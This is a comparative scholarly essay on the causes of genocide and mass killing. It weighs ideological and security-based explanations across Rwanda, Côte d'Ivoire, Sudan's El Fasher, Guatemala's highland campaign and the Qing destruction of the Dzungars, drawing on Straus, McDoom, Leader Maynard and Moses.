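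In Côte d'Ivoire, Gbagbo and the rebels kept returning to negotiations and agreed in 2007 to share power. The worst violence came after the 2010 election, which Ouattara won and Gbagbo refused to concede. About 3,000 people died before Ouattara's forces, with French and UN help, captured Gbagbo in April 2011. Both sides committed massacres. Straus distinguishes this electoral violence from exterminatory violence because Gbagbo's forces were trying to keep power by intimidating Ouattara's supporters, not to eliminate northerners.

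In his view, Houphouët-Boigny's legacy made that restraint more likely. Even politicians who used xenophobic language had grown up with the idea that the country contained many peoples and that leaders should talk to their opponents. A campaign to destroy northerners would have been hard to justify to the rest of the elite.

The 2010–11 crisis comes close to counting as mass killing under a threshold of 1,000 deaths a year, although the deaths were split between the two sides. Côte d'Ivoire is therefore better evidence about what prevents extermination than about what prevents mass killing in general.

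### Mali, Senegal and Sudan

Mali's government fought Tuareg rebels in the north in the 1990s. Soldiers and militias massacred Tuareg and Arab civilians, but the government negotiated, and in 1996 the two sides burned their weapons at a ceremony in Timbuktu. Separatists in Senegal's southern Casamance region have fought since the 1980s without provoking a campaign against their ethnic group. Straus found themes of dialogue and pluralism in the speeches of both countries' presidents. Neither rebellion came close to taking the capital, though, so these cases are weaker evidence than Côte d'Ivoire of how leaders act when they fear losing everything.

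Sudan's leaders had defined their nation as Arab and Islamic. In 2003 rebels from non-Arab groups attacked government forces in the western region of Darfur and raided an air base in El Fasher. The government armed Arab militias known as the Janjaweed, who destroyed villages and killed civilians from the same groups as the rebels. Most of the victims were Muslims, so the Arab part of that definition excluded them.

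### Was the threat really equal?

Rwanda and Côte d'Ivoire differed in other ways that could explain the outcome.

| | Rwanda | Côte d'Ivoire |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel advance | Within about 30 km of the capital in 1993 | Half the country, but not Abidjan |
| President | Died in the attack on his plane | Survived and stayed in power |
| Group linked to the rebels | About a tenth of the population, living all over the country | Well over a third if one counts immigrants, with many behind rebel lines |
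| Foreign troops | About 2,500 UN peacekeepers, cut to 270 in April 1994 | At their peak, about 10,000 French and UN troops |
| Economy | Short of land, dependent on aid and coffee | The world's largest cocoa producer, dependent on migrant labour |

Gbagbo had much to fear, though probably less than the Rwandan hardliners, and he had much less ability to exterminate. His forces could not reach most northerners, and attacking the millions who lived in the south would have risked a war in Abidjan. In Rwanda, identity cards recorded each person's ethnicity, and officials had long experience of mobilizing the population for communal work. A strategic theorist could therefore argue that Gbagbo refrained because extermination was impractical, whatever he thought of the nation.

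French troops kept the Ivorian rebels from advancing on Abidjan, which reduced the danger to Gbagbo, and the buffer zone between the armies reduced the opportunities for killing. Straus himself argued in *Foreign Affairs*, with the geographer Tom Bassett, that regional organizations were central to managing the Ivorian crisis. The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* gives some support to an explanation based on domestic politics, since it found that national political agendas, not foreign interventions, determine how atrocities end. But ending a genocide is different from preventing one. In Rwanda the UN withdrew most of its troops when a larger force might have mattered most.

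Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa economy makes it hard to know how much the national narrative contributed to restraint. Driving out migrants would have damaged the harvest that funded the government, and Houphouët-Boigny's welcoming language had served the cocoa economy. The narrative may partly reflect an economic interest that would have restrained leaders anyway. This doesn't refute Straus, because his theory counts economic incentives as one of the restraints.

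Much of the violence and restraint was also outside any president's control. For *The Dynamics of Restraint in Côte d'Ivoire*, Allouche and Zadi Zadi (2013) interviewed Young Patriots, soldiers, and traditional and religious leaders about "islands of peace" in the west, the region with the worst violence. They found that formal and informal local conditions helped limit the killing. A single national narrative can't explain why neighbouring places fared differently.

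### Did Straus read the narratives backwards?

A critic can also argue that both countries had a pluralist national story and an exclusionary one, and that Straus picked the one that matched the outcome in each case. Côte d'Ivoire had *ivoirité* as well as Houphouët-Boigny's pluralism. If genocide had followed in 2003, historians would surely have pointed to *ivoirité* as its ideological foundation. In Rwanda, Habyarimana often talked about unity and development, and Tutsi suffered little mass violence between his 1973 coup and the invasion.

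Straus has a reasonable reply. He looked for themes that recurred over decades, and *ivoirité* was a recent invention that other politicians contested, whereas every Hutu president had based his claim to rule on the revolution. His theory also combines several causes, so it doesn't predict genocide in Rwanda in 1980, when there was no war. Still, deciding which themes are "founding" depends heavily on the coder's judgement. It would be a much stronger test if coders who didn't know what happened next repeated the exercise on new countries. According to Turner, Straus himself says he used the five cases to build a theory, not to test one.

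Turner's main criticism is that Straus seems to take what politicians and other members of the elite told him in interviews at face value, even though he mentions the danger of doing so. Ivorian politicians have every reason to credit their own moderation for averting a disaster. This problem most affects Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, the cases that make the book original.

### McDoom's account of Rwanda

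Omar McDoom's *The path to genocide in Rwanda* (2020) gives less weight to a long-standing national story. He interviewed more than 300 Rwandans, and unlike Straus's prison study, his research compared participants with non-participants, and places where violence began early with places where it began late. He emphasizes security, opportunity and authority, arguing that the war made Hutu afraid, political upheaval gave extremists a chance to take power, and a strong state let them mobilize the population. McDoom estimates that one in five Hutu men took part, a slightly higher share than Straus's estimate.

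He claims that much of the radicalization came after the killing had started. If so, some of the hatred people expressed in May 1994 was a result of the genocide rather than its cause. This fits the accounts of the prisoners Straus interviewed, who reported good relations with their neighbours until the war. It also fits Straus's view, as Turner describes it, that leaders may not have intended genocide from the beginning and that the intention can develop during a conflict.

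McDoom (2022), in *Three thoughts on the relationship between ethnicity and violent conflict*, argues that scholars should not separate ethnicity and rationality so sharply, and that extremism grows out of conflict within ethnic groups as well as between them. Most of the first politicians the hardliners killed in April 1994 were Hutu rivals. They had grown up with the same story about the revolution, and some had negotiated peace with the RPF. So the founding narrative can't explain why the hardliners won, but it can help explain why so many officials then accepted that all Tutsi were the enemy.

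McDoom and Straus agree that the threat was real and that fear mattered more than hatred for most participants. They differ mainly on how much the older ideology added. Rwanda is strong evidence against the view that mass participation requires deep hatred, but weak evidence that security logic alone is enough, because the leaders' idea of the threat already included every Tutsi.

### El Fasher, 2025

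Sudan has since become a new case, involving some of the same participants. In 2023 war broke out between the Sudanese army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed. By 2025 El Fasher was the last major city in Darfur outside RSF control, so the RSF had an obvious military reason to want it. The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) reported that the RSF besieged the city for 18 months, cut off its food and trapped the inhabitants by digging trenches around it. Most of the inhabitants were Zaghawa, Fur or members of other non-Arab groups. The army began to withdraw on 25 October 2025, and the RSF entered the next morning.

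UN News' *'El Obeid must not become the next crime scene' warn UN investigators* (2026) puts the number of dead at more than 6,000 in three days. The true figure may be far higher. Nathaniel Raymond, whose laboratory at Yale tracks the war by satellite, told a British parliamentary committee in *Written Testimony* (2026) that as many as 60,000 may have died. He based this partly on more than 150 piles that look like clusters of bodies.

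The worst killing came just after the organized defence had collapsed. RSF fighters asked people near the airport whether they were soldiers or civilians and shot the men whatever they answered. They killed children as young as two. At Jabal Wana, outside the city, fighters told their victims that if the Arabs had killed them in 2003, they would not have come back to fight in 2023. Rwandan organizers made almost the same argument about RPF members who had gone into exile as children, saying that an incomplete extermination leaves enemies for the next war. Other fighters shouted "slaves", and women who could pass as Arab were spared rape. The mission's witnesses heard members of the same force express fear of future enemies, a desire for revenge, and contempt, often in the same days.

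The mission concluded that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference. Amnesty International found crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing, the forcible removal of a group from a territory (allAfrica, *RSF Atrocities in El Fasher 'A Stain on the Conscience of Humanity'*, 2026). There is evidence for each reading. Fighters hunted down people who were trying to leave, which makes little sense if they only wanted the city empty. But they also held many captives for ransom, with the highest prices for Zaghawa, and usually freed those whose families paid. An organization intent on killing every Zaghawa would not normally release them for money.

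In Graef Lakin's interview, *All the fundamentals of genocide are present*, Straus pointed to war, an ideology that ranks citizens by identity, and weak restraints as causes of the violence in El Fasher, and he also mentioned competition for land and water. These causes match his account of the 2003 violence, but El Fasher isn't independent confirmation of that account, because the region and the victims are the same and the RSF came out of the earlier militias.

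The RSF also complicates the method of reading leaders' speeches. It presents itself as secular and opposed to the old elite in Khartoum, and in February 2025 it and its allies signed a founding charter that promised a secular, democratic state with equal rights. A researcher coding that charter would have expected restraint. Straus could answer that a wartime document matters less than decades of Arab nationalism, but he would then need a rule for deciding whose narrative counts when the killers are fighting the state.

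The RSF has also killed civilians in mostly Arab areas. In June 2024 its fighters killed at least 100 people in Wad al-Noura, a village in Gezira, the farming state south of Khartoum. But they did not hunt people down by ethnicity across the state, the way they did around El Fasher. That difference supports Straus, although revenge could also explain it, since the RSF besieged El Fasher for 18 months but took Gezira's capital quickly.

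## Guatemala, 1981–1983: killing villagers to defeat guerrillas

Guatemala's army had a clearer military reason to attack civilians than Rwanda's government did. The guerrillas relied on Maya villagers for food, shelter and recruits, and the villagers were much easier to find. Leader Maynard chose Guatemala, along with the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, as a hard case for his view that mass killing always depends on ideology.

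### What the army did in the highlands

Guatemala's civil war grew out of a failed revolt in November 1960 and lasted until 1996. In the 1960s the guerrillas were few and operated mostly in the east, among ladinos (Spanish speakers who don't identify as indigenous). In the 1970s new groups, above all the Guerrilla Army of the Poor (EGP), won support in the western highlands, where most people are Maya. The army began large sweeps through the highlands in 1981, under President Romeo Lucas García. General Efraín Ríos Montt, who seized power in March 1982, intensified them. He lost power in another coup in August 1983.

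The fullest account is *Guatemala*, the 1999 report of the Commission for Historical Clarification, a truth commission that the government and the guerrillas agreed to set up during their peace talks. The commission documented more than 42,000 victims, according to Human Rights Watch. It attributed 93% of the cases to the state and allied paramilitaries and 3% to the guerrillas. It also attributed 626 massacres to the army and its allies and 32 to the guerrillas. The army took part in 85% of the cases. Civil patrols, militias into which the army drafted village men, took part in 18%, often alongside soldiers.

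The commission estimated that more than 200,000 people died or disappeared over the whole war. Some writers, including Palcu-Johnston, wrongly give that figure for 1981–83 alone. Nobody has a reliable count for the worst two years, though the dead certainly numbered in the tens of thousands. The killing was concentrated in time, with 91% of the documented violations falling between 1978 and 1984.

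The commission studied four highland regions to decide whether the army had committed genocide there. Before most massacres, soldiers gathered the whole community, surrounded the village, or waited for a market day or celebration. They tried to kill as many people as possible. They also burned houses and crops, leaving survivors without food. In the Ixil region, around Nebaj, Cotzal and Chajul, the army razed 70% to 90% of the villages and bombed people who had fled.

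Some of the army's plans survive. Victory 82, the campaign plan for 1982, defined the mission as "to annihilate the guerrillas and parallel organisations". Parallel organisations could include a peasant league, a church group or a village committee. The next year's plan, Firmness 83-1, ordered units to use as many patrolmen as possible to "raze all collective works", meaning the fields that villagers farmed together. The records of Operation Sofía, a sweep through the Ixil area in the summer of 1982, contain an order to exterminate the "subversive elements" there. None of these phrases mentions the Maya. The officers wrote about villagers as part of the enemy's organization or as its food supply.

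The commission concluded that the army had committed genocide in all four regions, "whatever the cause, motive or final objective" of the killing. The victims included children who could not have been military targets, and the only thing all the victims had in common was their ethnicity. Legally, a government that destroys part of an ethnic group to win a war commits genocide, as does one that acts out of hatred, so the finding doesn't settle which explanation is right.

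The army wiped out many Maya communities, but it did not try to exterminate the Maya as a whole, who made up roughly half the population. It resettled survivors under guard and put hundreds of thousands of Maya men into the civil patrols.

### The strategic reading

Mao Zedong compared guerrillas to fish and the people to the water they swim in. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) tested whether governments that can't catch the guerrillas attack the civilians instead. Guerrillas avoid open battle and are hard to defeat directly, but they often rely on local civilians for supplies, and civilians can't hide as easily. A government that is losing patience, or losing the war, therefore has a strong incentive to attack the civilians.

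The study covers all 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. In a companion chapter, Huth and Valentino again set the threshold for mass killing at 50,000 intentional deaths. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the guerrillas had strong active support from the local population, or when they posed a major military threat to the regime. Guatemala fits the first condition well, and its officers thought it met the second.

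These results show when governments commit mass killing more clearly than they show why. High civilian support for the rebels gives a government a reason to attack villagers, but massacres can also increase that support by driving people to the rebels. Data on whole wars make it hard to tell which came first. An army that despises a minority may also be more likely to face guerrillas with wide support among that minority.

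Conflicts over land may also contribute to such killing. In *Civilized Barbarism* (2023), a study of 193 colonial wars from 1816 to 2003, Paul MacDonald suggests that the presence of settlers can harden racial attitudes and start violent competition over land and labour. Guatemala was not a colony, but the highlands had some of the same conflicts. The commission found that large landowners took part in many rural abuses, sometimes with the army, to settle disputes with peasants by force.

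Palcu-Johnston's result conflicts with the 2004 study. In his data, mass killing was not strongly associated with guerrilla war, but it was with what he calls symmetrical war, in which both sides are about equally matched. His threshold for mass killing was far below 50,000 deaths, and he looked at the year in which a mass killing began, so the two studies address somewhat different questions. He also treated guerrilla wars as one category, while the strongest argument in the 2004 study concerns guerrillas with wide civilian support. Still, the disagreement suggests that guerrilla war by itself isn't a very reliable predictor of mass killing.

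The strategic reading fits Guatemala better than it fits most cases. According to the commission, the army saw groups of Maya as a source of supplies, recruits and hiding places for the guerrillas. This is almost exactly the reasoning Valentino and colleagues describe. The massacres followed the guerrillas into the highlands and became much rarer once the army regained control there. The army also massacred people who weren't Maya. In December 1982, after guerrillas ambushed a convoy, special forces killed more than 200 people in Dos Erres, a village in the northern lowlands where most of the settlers were ladinos.

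The commission concluded that the guerrillas never had the military strength to threaten the state's survival, and that the army deliberately exaggerated both the danger and the villagers' ties to the rebels. But the commission was judging in hindsight. In 1981 Guatemala's officers had recently watched the Sandinistas, a left-wing guerrilla movement, overthrow the government of Nicaragua, and guerrillas in neighbouring El Salvador had just launched a national offensive. The officers could have sincerely believed the threat was serious, even if they badly overestimated it.

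Two features of the violence are harder to explain strategically. People who surrendered to the army or were captured by it continued to suffer abuses, even though they were completely under its control. Soldiers also killed small children deliberately and at close range, sometimes by beating them against walls. Survivors reported that soldiers talked about destroying the guerrillas' "seed", the same reasoning about future enemies that the killers used in Rwanda and El Fasher.

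### Leader Maynard's six ideas in Guatemala

Leader Maynard accepts that the army killed to win the war, but denies that the war explains why it chose to win by killing civilians. On his account, six ideas make such killing look reasonable and legitimate, and there is evidence for all six in Guatemala, though some of it is much stronger than the rest.

The evidence is strongest that the army saw its victims as a threat. The commission found that the army treated Maya groups as an "actual or potential" base for the guerrillas. The word "potential" could cover almost anyone, because an entire region could support guerrillas one day. In February 1982 the CIA reported that the army believed the whole Ixil population supported the EGP guerrillas. The CIA expected the army to give no quarter to combatants or noncombatants.

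Francisco Bianchi, Ríos Montt's press secretary, portrayed the victims as guilty. In July 1982 he told the *New York Times* that the guerrillas had won over many Indians, who were therefore subversives. He answered the objection that the army was massacring innocent people by saying that "they weren't innocent. They had sold out to subversion." This reasoning made feeding a guerrilla, perhaps at gunpoint, a crime that deserved death. The state tried some suspected guerrillas in special courts that denied them due process, but the villagers got no trial.

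Leader Maynard's third idea, the denial of any common identity between victims and nation, fits Guatemala less well. Soldiers destroyed Maya ceremonial centres and singled out Maya language and dress for repression. An army study of the Ixil area listed as one option "ladinizing" the Ixil until they no longer existed as a separate culture. But the government also told the Maya that they were Guatemalans, and it recruited many of them as soldiers and patrolmen. Its message was roughly that they could belong to the nation if they obeyed the army and, for some officers, if they also became less different. This was a harsh nationalism, but the Hutu extremists of 1994 offered the Tutsi no comparable way to belong.

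The army taught its men to see killing as soldierly. Recruits to the Kaibiles, the special forces unit that carried out the Dos Erres massacre, had to kill animals and eat them raw to prove their courage, and their code described a Kaibil as "a killing machine". This training is useful evidence because it came before the massacres. It also has a strategic explanation, since an army that plans to massacre villagers needs soldiers who will do it. But special forces in many countries go through brutal training and are never ordered to massacre villagers.

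The promised benefits were more ordinary than the utopias of Stalin or Hitler. The plans that followed Victory 82 and Firmness 83 were named for institutional renewal and national stability, so the officers seem to have wanted a pacified countryside and an eventual return to constitutional government. They could easily have pursued those goals without massacres. In Leader Maynard's theory, the danger lies in treating a large but uncertain future benefit as if it were as certain as the immediate harm. That could well describe the officers' planning, though the plans give little direct evidence of it.

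Perhaps the most revealing idea is that no alternative was left, as when Bianchi said that the army clearly "had to" kill Indians. The commission lists three options that the state rejected: reaching political agreements with disaffected civilians, moving people away from the fighting, and arresting insurgents. But Ríos Montt's government did offer an amnesty in June 1982, and the army moved many survivors into new settlements that it controlled. Its officers therefore knew about other methods and used them, but usually in combination with massacres.

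Leader Maynard argues that an ideology can govern the behaviour of people who don't believe in it once it is part of the institutions around them. The civil patrols illustrate this. Many patrolmen killed neighbours who shared their language and religion, and if a man refused to serve, the army might treat him as a guerrilla. A patrolman's private opinion of the victims mattered much less than the army's rule about who counted as the enemy.

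### Racism and dehumanization

Leader Maynard's 2014 article listed six "justificatory mechanisms" that correspond closely to these ideas. Threat and guilt appear in both lists. What he called "virtuetalk" became the idea of soldierly duty, "future-bias" became the promise of benefits, and "deagentification", the belief that events leave the killers no choice, became the lack of alternatives. The main change is that the 2022 list replaces dehumanization, which came first in 2014, with the denial of common identity. The newer idea is weaker and covers more cases, because people can treat others as foreigners or traitors without thinking them subhuman. Even in 2014 he said that perpetrators don't need all six mechanisms to see an atrocity as justified, so his theory has never required dehumanization.

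The 2014 article also defines dehumanization broadly, as portraying victims as inhuman, subhuman "or in other ways inferior". By that standard, Guatemala's army probably dehumanized the Maya. The commission concluded that the state had repeatedly expressed racism as a doctrine of superiority, and that this racism was a basic factor in explaining why the attacks on Maya communities were so indiscriminate and brutal. Under the stricter definition, seeing people as less than human, the evidence is mixed. A government that thinks a group backward may still want to educate, convert or conscript it, and Guatemala's government did all three.

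The cruelty of the killings does not settle whether they depended on dehumanizing ideology. Soldiers and patrolmen tortured, impaled and burned people, and cut open pregnant women. According to the commission, these acts were meant to terrorize the population and destroy the bonds that held communities together, and soldiers sometimes forced people to watch or take part. Some of the killers may have acted from contempt, but a commander who felt none could have ordered the same acts to frighten other villages.

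The commission's finding on racism explains the scope of the killing more convincingly than its timing. Racism against the Maya goes back to the Spanish conquest, but the army did not destroy hundreds of villages in every decade. Once the war reached the highlands, racism made it easier for officers to treat a whole region as the enemy and ignore differences between families. Most of the evidence for security logic in Guatemala concerns the decision to attack civilians, while most of the evidence for racism concerns how many of them the army was willing to attack.

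### The milder campaigns of the 1960s

Between 1966 and 1968, the army and allied death squads killed several thousand people in eastern Guatemala, most of them ladinos, while defeating guerrilla groups that numbered only a few hundred. Palcu-Johnston describes the counterinsurgency of the 1960s and early 1970s as aggressive but without many civilian casualties, which understates the killing a little. A study with a threshold of 1,000 deaths a year might well count it as mass killing, but it was far smaller than the campaign of 1981–1983.

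Much of the ideology was the same in both periods. The army was already fiercely anticommunist in the 1960s, and its officers were learning the National Security Doctrine that Argentina's officers also used. The size and location of the rebellion did change. The strategic account easily explains the difference, since guerrillas with tens of thousands of civilian supporters are more dangerous than a few hundred with little support.

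The change of location also brought a change of ethnicity, so the comparison can't separate the effect of threat from that of racism. The army's choice of victims also differed. Death squads often worked from lists of named suspects drawn up by military intelligence, while soldiers in the highlands often killed everyone they found. A strategic theorist could point out that the army had few informants there and few officers who spoke Mayan languages, so it could not tell supporters from bystanders. But soldiers didn't need informants to know that babies were not guerrillas. The army also had other choices, such as moving people away, and it is at least plausible that officers would have considered them more seriously if the villagers had been ladinos. Dos Erres shows, however, that being ladino was far from complete protection.

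### Nicaragua

Palcu-Johnston opens by comparing Guatemala with Nicaragua. Both countries had a history of Spanish colonization and repressive government, an agricultural economy, widespread poverty that fed support for the left, and US-backed right-wing dictators. Both also fought left-wing guerrillas in the 1960s and 1970s. But Nicaragua's government never tried to eliminate a whole section of the population.

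The Nicaraguan case is useful but not decisive evidence against the ambitious strategic account. In 1978 and 1979 the National Guard of Nicaragua's ruler, Anastasio Somoza, bombed rebellious cities and killed many thousands of civilians. But the war differed from Guatemala's, because much of it took place in towns, large parts of the business class had turned against Somoza, and it ended quickly. The Guard had no isolated region whose people it could blame for the rebellion and then destroy. An ideological theorist would add that most Nicaraguans in the war zone, both rebels and soldiers, belonged to the same ethnic majority, so Somoza had no existing category of people to treat as the enemy.

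The two cases also weren't independent. Guatemala's officers saw Somoza fall in July 1979 and had reason to conclude that a dictator who let a rebellion spread would lose everything. They therefore felt more threatened than he had at a comparable stage.

El Salvador makes the ethnic explanation less convincing. Its army and rural population were mostly of the same ethnicity, yet the army also massacred villagers to deprive guerrillas of support. In December 1981, a US-trained battalion killed close to 1,000 people, many of them children, in and around the village of El Mozote. But Guatemala's campaign was larger and destroyed more communities, and El Salvador had no equivalent of the Ixil, an entire people whom the Guatemalan army identified as hostile.

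### Is security thinking itself an ideology?

Leader Maynard calls mass killing a form of "ideologically radicalised security politics". Every state has ideas about war, policing and threats, and he argues that these are as ideological as ideas about the economy. Hardliners start from ordinary concerns, such as defending the state and punishing crime, and extend them until civilians look like legitimate targets. He therefore objects to Harff's distinction between ideological and retributive genocides, which classes Guatemala as retributive. Punishing rebels and removing threats, he argues, can also be deeply ideological. Harff's own measure partly supports his view, since it counts national security regimes as exclusionary.

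His claim could make the dispute untestable. His definition of ideology is so broad that every organized mass killing will involve one, so no case could show that ideology was unnecessary. Strategic theorists can also make their account untestable by treating a leader's every belief, however bizarre, as an input to his calculations, since no case could then show that calculation was insufficient.

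Leader Maynard replies that the argument is circular only when researchers infer the ideas from the violence the ideas are supposed to explain. For Guatemala, researchers can use earlier evidence. Officers learned the National Security Doctrine years before 1981, and the Kaibiles' training also came before the killing. Bianchi's interview and the campaign plans are weaker evidence because they date from the period of the killing, and officials might have found the justification after choosing the policy.

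The ambitious strategic account also predicts that ruthless officers in the same position would choose much the same policy whatever they believed. Guatemala's officers did not all agree. Héctor Gramajo, a general who helped design Victory 82, told the anthropologist Jennifer Schirmer in an interview published in 1991 that the new strategy had been to provide development for 70% of the population and kill 30%, whereas the army had previously killed 100%. His figures are not literal, but they describe two policies towards the same guerrillas, which supports Leader Maynard's view that the war left room for choice. Gramajo recommended the new policy as more humane and less costly, and the strategic account would predict the second of those reasons.

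A more useful question may be whether the army's beliefs about a village changed with the evidence. A commander who attacks a village because he thinks it feeds guerrillas should stop if he learns that it doesn't. If no evidence could change his belief, it isn't an estimate of the threat. The record in Guatemala is mixed. Villages that formed patrols and submitted to the army often survived, so officers did respond to what people did. But soldiers kept abusing people who had surrendered, and they killed infants, who had done nothing the army could have judged them by. Security logic explains much of the campaign, but these killings also required a fixed belief about what kind of people the Maya in those regions were.

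## The Dzungars, 1755–1758: destroying a people to end a frontier threat

The Qing dynasty, the Manchu rulers of China, came much closer to extermination than Guatemala's army, which wanted most of the Maya alive and obedient. In the 1750s the Qing destroyed the Dzungars (also spelled Zunghar or Jungar), a Mongol people of what is now northern Xinjiang and eastern Kazakhstan. The Dzungars had fought the Qing on and off for almost seventy years, and the Qing sent other Mongols to help kill them. Both facts make the case a good candidate for extermination driven by security.

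### From rivalry to massacre

The Dzungars were a confederation of western Mongol, or Oirat, tribes. Richard Pilkington's encyclopedia article *Zunghars* traces their rise from the early seventeenth century. In 1688 they invaded Outer Mongolia, whose people turned to the Qing for protection. Qing armies fought them there in the 1690s, drove them out of Tibet in 1720 and faced them in Mongolia again in 1731. The two sides made a truce in 1739.

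The best-known account in English is Peter Perdue's *China Marches West* (2005). According to a review of the book in World History Connected, the Dzungars also weakened the Qing hold over other Mongols and the emperor's legitimacy as a Buddhist ruler. They were a rival empire that other Mongols might have chosen to follow.

After their ruler died in 1745, the Dzungars fell into civil war. Amursana, who had lost the struggle for power, fled to the Qing in 1754, and the Qianlong emperor saw an opportunity to invade. In the spring of 1755, Qianlong sent at least 50,000 troops, who handed out leaflets promising rewards and protection to anyone who complied. The Dzungars hardly resisted, and the army went home that summer. Amursana expected to govern the whole country, but the emperor divided it into four and gave him one part. Amursana rebelled, and Qianlong sent a much larger army in 1756.

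David Brophy argues in *The Qing Extermination of the Zünghars* (2023) that the policy of mass killing resulted from the Qing failure to absorb the Dzungars. In his instructions to exterminate, the emperor named the "mahachin", Dzungars who had fled the invasion or were still holding out.

Qianlong's edicts were inconsistent. In one, he told commanders to "show no mercy at all to these rebels" but to save the old and weak. In the same edict, he complained that earlier campaigns had been too lenient and warned that trouble would return once the troops withdrew. He also told commanders to accept surrender only from leaders who came in person and prostrated themselves, because he believed an offer sent by messenger had to be a trick. Later he demanded the death of all able-bodied men and reserved the surviving women as slaves for his troops.

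The Qianlong emperor rewarded commanders who carried out massacres and punished those who merely took territory, so an officer unsure of the emperor's wishes was safer killing too many people than too few. Russian officials in Siberia reported that Manchu troops were killing men, women and children. Yet in the autumn of 1757 the emperor was still criticizing two of his leading generals for holding back.

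### How many died

The usual figure for the Dzungar population before the war is 600,000. Perdue estimates that the Qing killed 30% of them, that smallpox killed 40%, and that 30% survived in exile or slavery. Owen Lattimore, also working from Chinese sources, estimated that 50% were killed and 20% died of smallpox. Ilya Zlatkin, who relied mostly on Russian sources, thought only 7% survived and did not separate the causes of death.

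These numbers are less precise than they look. The population figure and Perdue's shares for killing and smallpox match those of Wei Yuan, a Qing scholar born in 1794, decades after the events. Kazakhs also raided the Dzungars, killing and enslaving many in revenge for earlier attacks. But even the lower estimate means Qing troops killed about 180,000 people, and the war and the hunger it caused must have made the epidemic worse.

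Some Dzungars survived as refugees. In *Jungar Refugees and the Making of Empire on Qing China's Kazakh Frontier*, Levey (2014) used previously unstudied Manchu documents to follow them after 1759. He objects to histories that see the Dzungar collapse only through Qing violence.

### Did the killing follow the threat?

The Dzungars were most dangerous between 1688 and 1731, when the Qing used war, trade and alliances against them and, according to Pilkington, did not use massacre to manage nomads. By 1756 civil war had broken them, and Amursana could not raise more than 10,000 men when he returned. The killing therefore came when the threat was small. This is consistent with the strategic account, because a ruler may fear a rival for decades and strike only when the rival is weak. But it means the emperor was worried mainly about what the Dzungars might become again.

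Historians disagree about whether the killing eased after Amursana fled to Russia in the summer of 1757 and died there of smallpox. Perdue thinks it did, because the danger had receded and Qianlong didn't want to drive the remaining Dzungars into a rebellion that was about to break out in Turkestan. Fred Bergholz thinks the armies went on killing every Oirat they could find until 1759. If Perdue is right, Qianlong eased off when further killing began to work against his interests, as security logic predicts. Perdue's evidence is probably better, since he used Chinese primary sources and Bergholz used mostly Russian secondary ones. But those Chinese records come from Qianlong's own government, and he commissioned a one-sided official history.

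The surrender test gives different results before and after the revolt. In 1755 the Qing accepted surrender and sent most of the army home. After the revolt, the emperor no longer trusted Dzungar offers to submit. He said that he had to wipe the Dzungars out only because "they repeatedly submitted and then rebelled". Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem: one side would keep the peace if it could trust the other's promise, but the other can't make its promise believable. Nomads could submit when an army arrived and regroup after it left. If no promise could bind them, killing the men who could fight might look like the only way to secure a lasting peace, even to a ruler who felt no hatred.

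Threat alone could plausibly lead to something close to extermination, but it does not explain why the emperor held the betrayal by Amursana and his followers against the many other Dzungars who had not broken their word.

Qianlong responded differently to another rebellion. In 1756 the Khalkha, the Mongols of Outer Mongolia, rose against the Qing, and he had to pull his Mongol troops out of Dzungaria. The Qing crushed the revolt and executed its leader, Chingünjav, with his whole family, but did not try to destroy the Khalkha. They had been Qing subjects since 1691 and had no recent empire of their own, so they were presumably less dangerous. Qianlong could clearly distinguish rebels from the rest of their people when he expected the rest to stay loyal.

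### Who was spared, and why

Most of the emperor's written orders did not call for outright extermination. The Qing gave many women, children and old men to Manchu soldiers and loyal Mongols as bondservants, and forbade them to keep their former names. According to Yanagiasawa, the government moved other Oirats to Manchuria and neighbouring Hulun Buir in 1757–58. In 1771 the Torghuts, an Oirat people who had lived on the Volga, migrated to northern Xinjiang, where the Qing accepted their submission and gave them pasture, according to the historian Onuma. A government that thought Oirat descent was itself dangerous would hardly have done this.

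The Qing state wanted the Dzungars to stop existing as a people. It confiscated their genealogies, destroyed their herds and settlements, and brought in nomads from Mongolia and Manchuria to take their place. Most Dzungar documents burned during the campaign. Some of this had a security purpose, because people without leaders, herds or a common name would struggle to form another confederation.

Ethnic exclusion explains little about the destruction of the Dzungars. The Manchus were a minority in the empire they ruled, and its official doctrine was pluralist. In 1755 Qianlong rejected the older idea that only Han Chinese could be subjects of China, and Qing writers described inner and outer peoples as one family. A researcher who read his pronouncements the way Straus read African presidents' speeches would have predicted restraint.

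The Dzungars were excluded for disloyalty. Mongols could belong to the Qing family of peoples if they submitted, but the Dzungars had submitted and then turned on the emperor. He accused them of turning their back on civilization. A victory inscription of 1758 called them demons who "made men their food", but this dehumanizing language came after much of the killing and may have served mainly to justify it. The emperor complained more persistently of ingratitude and treachery, which are accusations people make against other humans.

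The emperor was also angry. Pilkington believes that Amursana's betrayal humiliated him and that he wanted revenge and a warning to the rest of his empire. Pilkington sees the sending of 50,000 soldiers after one fugitive as a sign of personal loathing, but it could equally have been prudence, since a popular leader at large might restart the war. Security seems to have been the main motive for destroying the Dzungars, but probably not the only one.

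### Moses and "permanent security"

The historian A. Dirk Moses thinks reasoning of this kind drives most mass violence against civilians. In *The Problems of Genocide* (2021), he calls its aim "permanent security". His *Genocide as Category Mistake* defines this as the attempt by states, or by armed groups that want to found them, to become invulnerable to present and future threats. Nobody can achieve that, so the attempt has no natural stopping point.

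Moses (2025), in *The Problems of Genocide Need to be Taken Seriously*, separates pre-emption, which deals with an imminent attack, from prevention, which deals with attacks that may come years later. Moses argues roughly that when some members of a group resist or rebel, the state comes to regard the whole group as a danger, a step he calls securitization. The state then tries to stop anyone who might resist in future. No one can prove that a child will grow up harmless, so everyone in the group becomes a target. Qianlong's complaint that leniency would only bring further trouble fits this argument closely, although he usually spared the children.

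Moses took the phrase "permanent security" from Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded one of the SS units that shot Jews in the occupied Soviet Union. At his trial in 1947, Ohlendorf said his men had killed children because the children of murdered parents would grow up to be as dangerous as the parents, an answer Di Caro quotes in *When 'permanent security' means endless war*. Moses rejects this as a justification but thinks it shows how states reason when they kill in this way, including colonial powers whose settlers said of indigenous children that "nits make lice".

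*Dirk Moses on the Diplomacy of Genocide* (Laczó 2021) presents Moses's view that racial or religious prejudice does not by itself cause mass violence, because a group has to look threatening first. Moses also thinks the legal concept of genocide hides this. People take genocide to mean killing others purely for who they are, so a government can defend itself by pointing to a rebellion.

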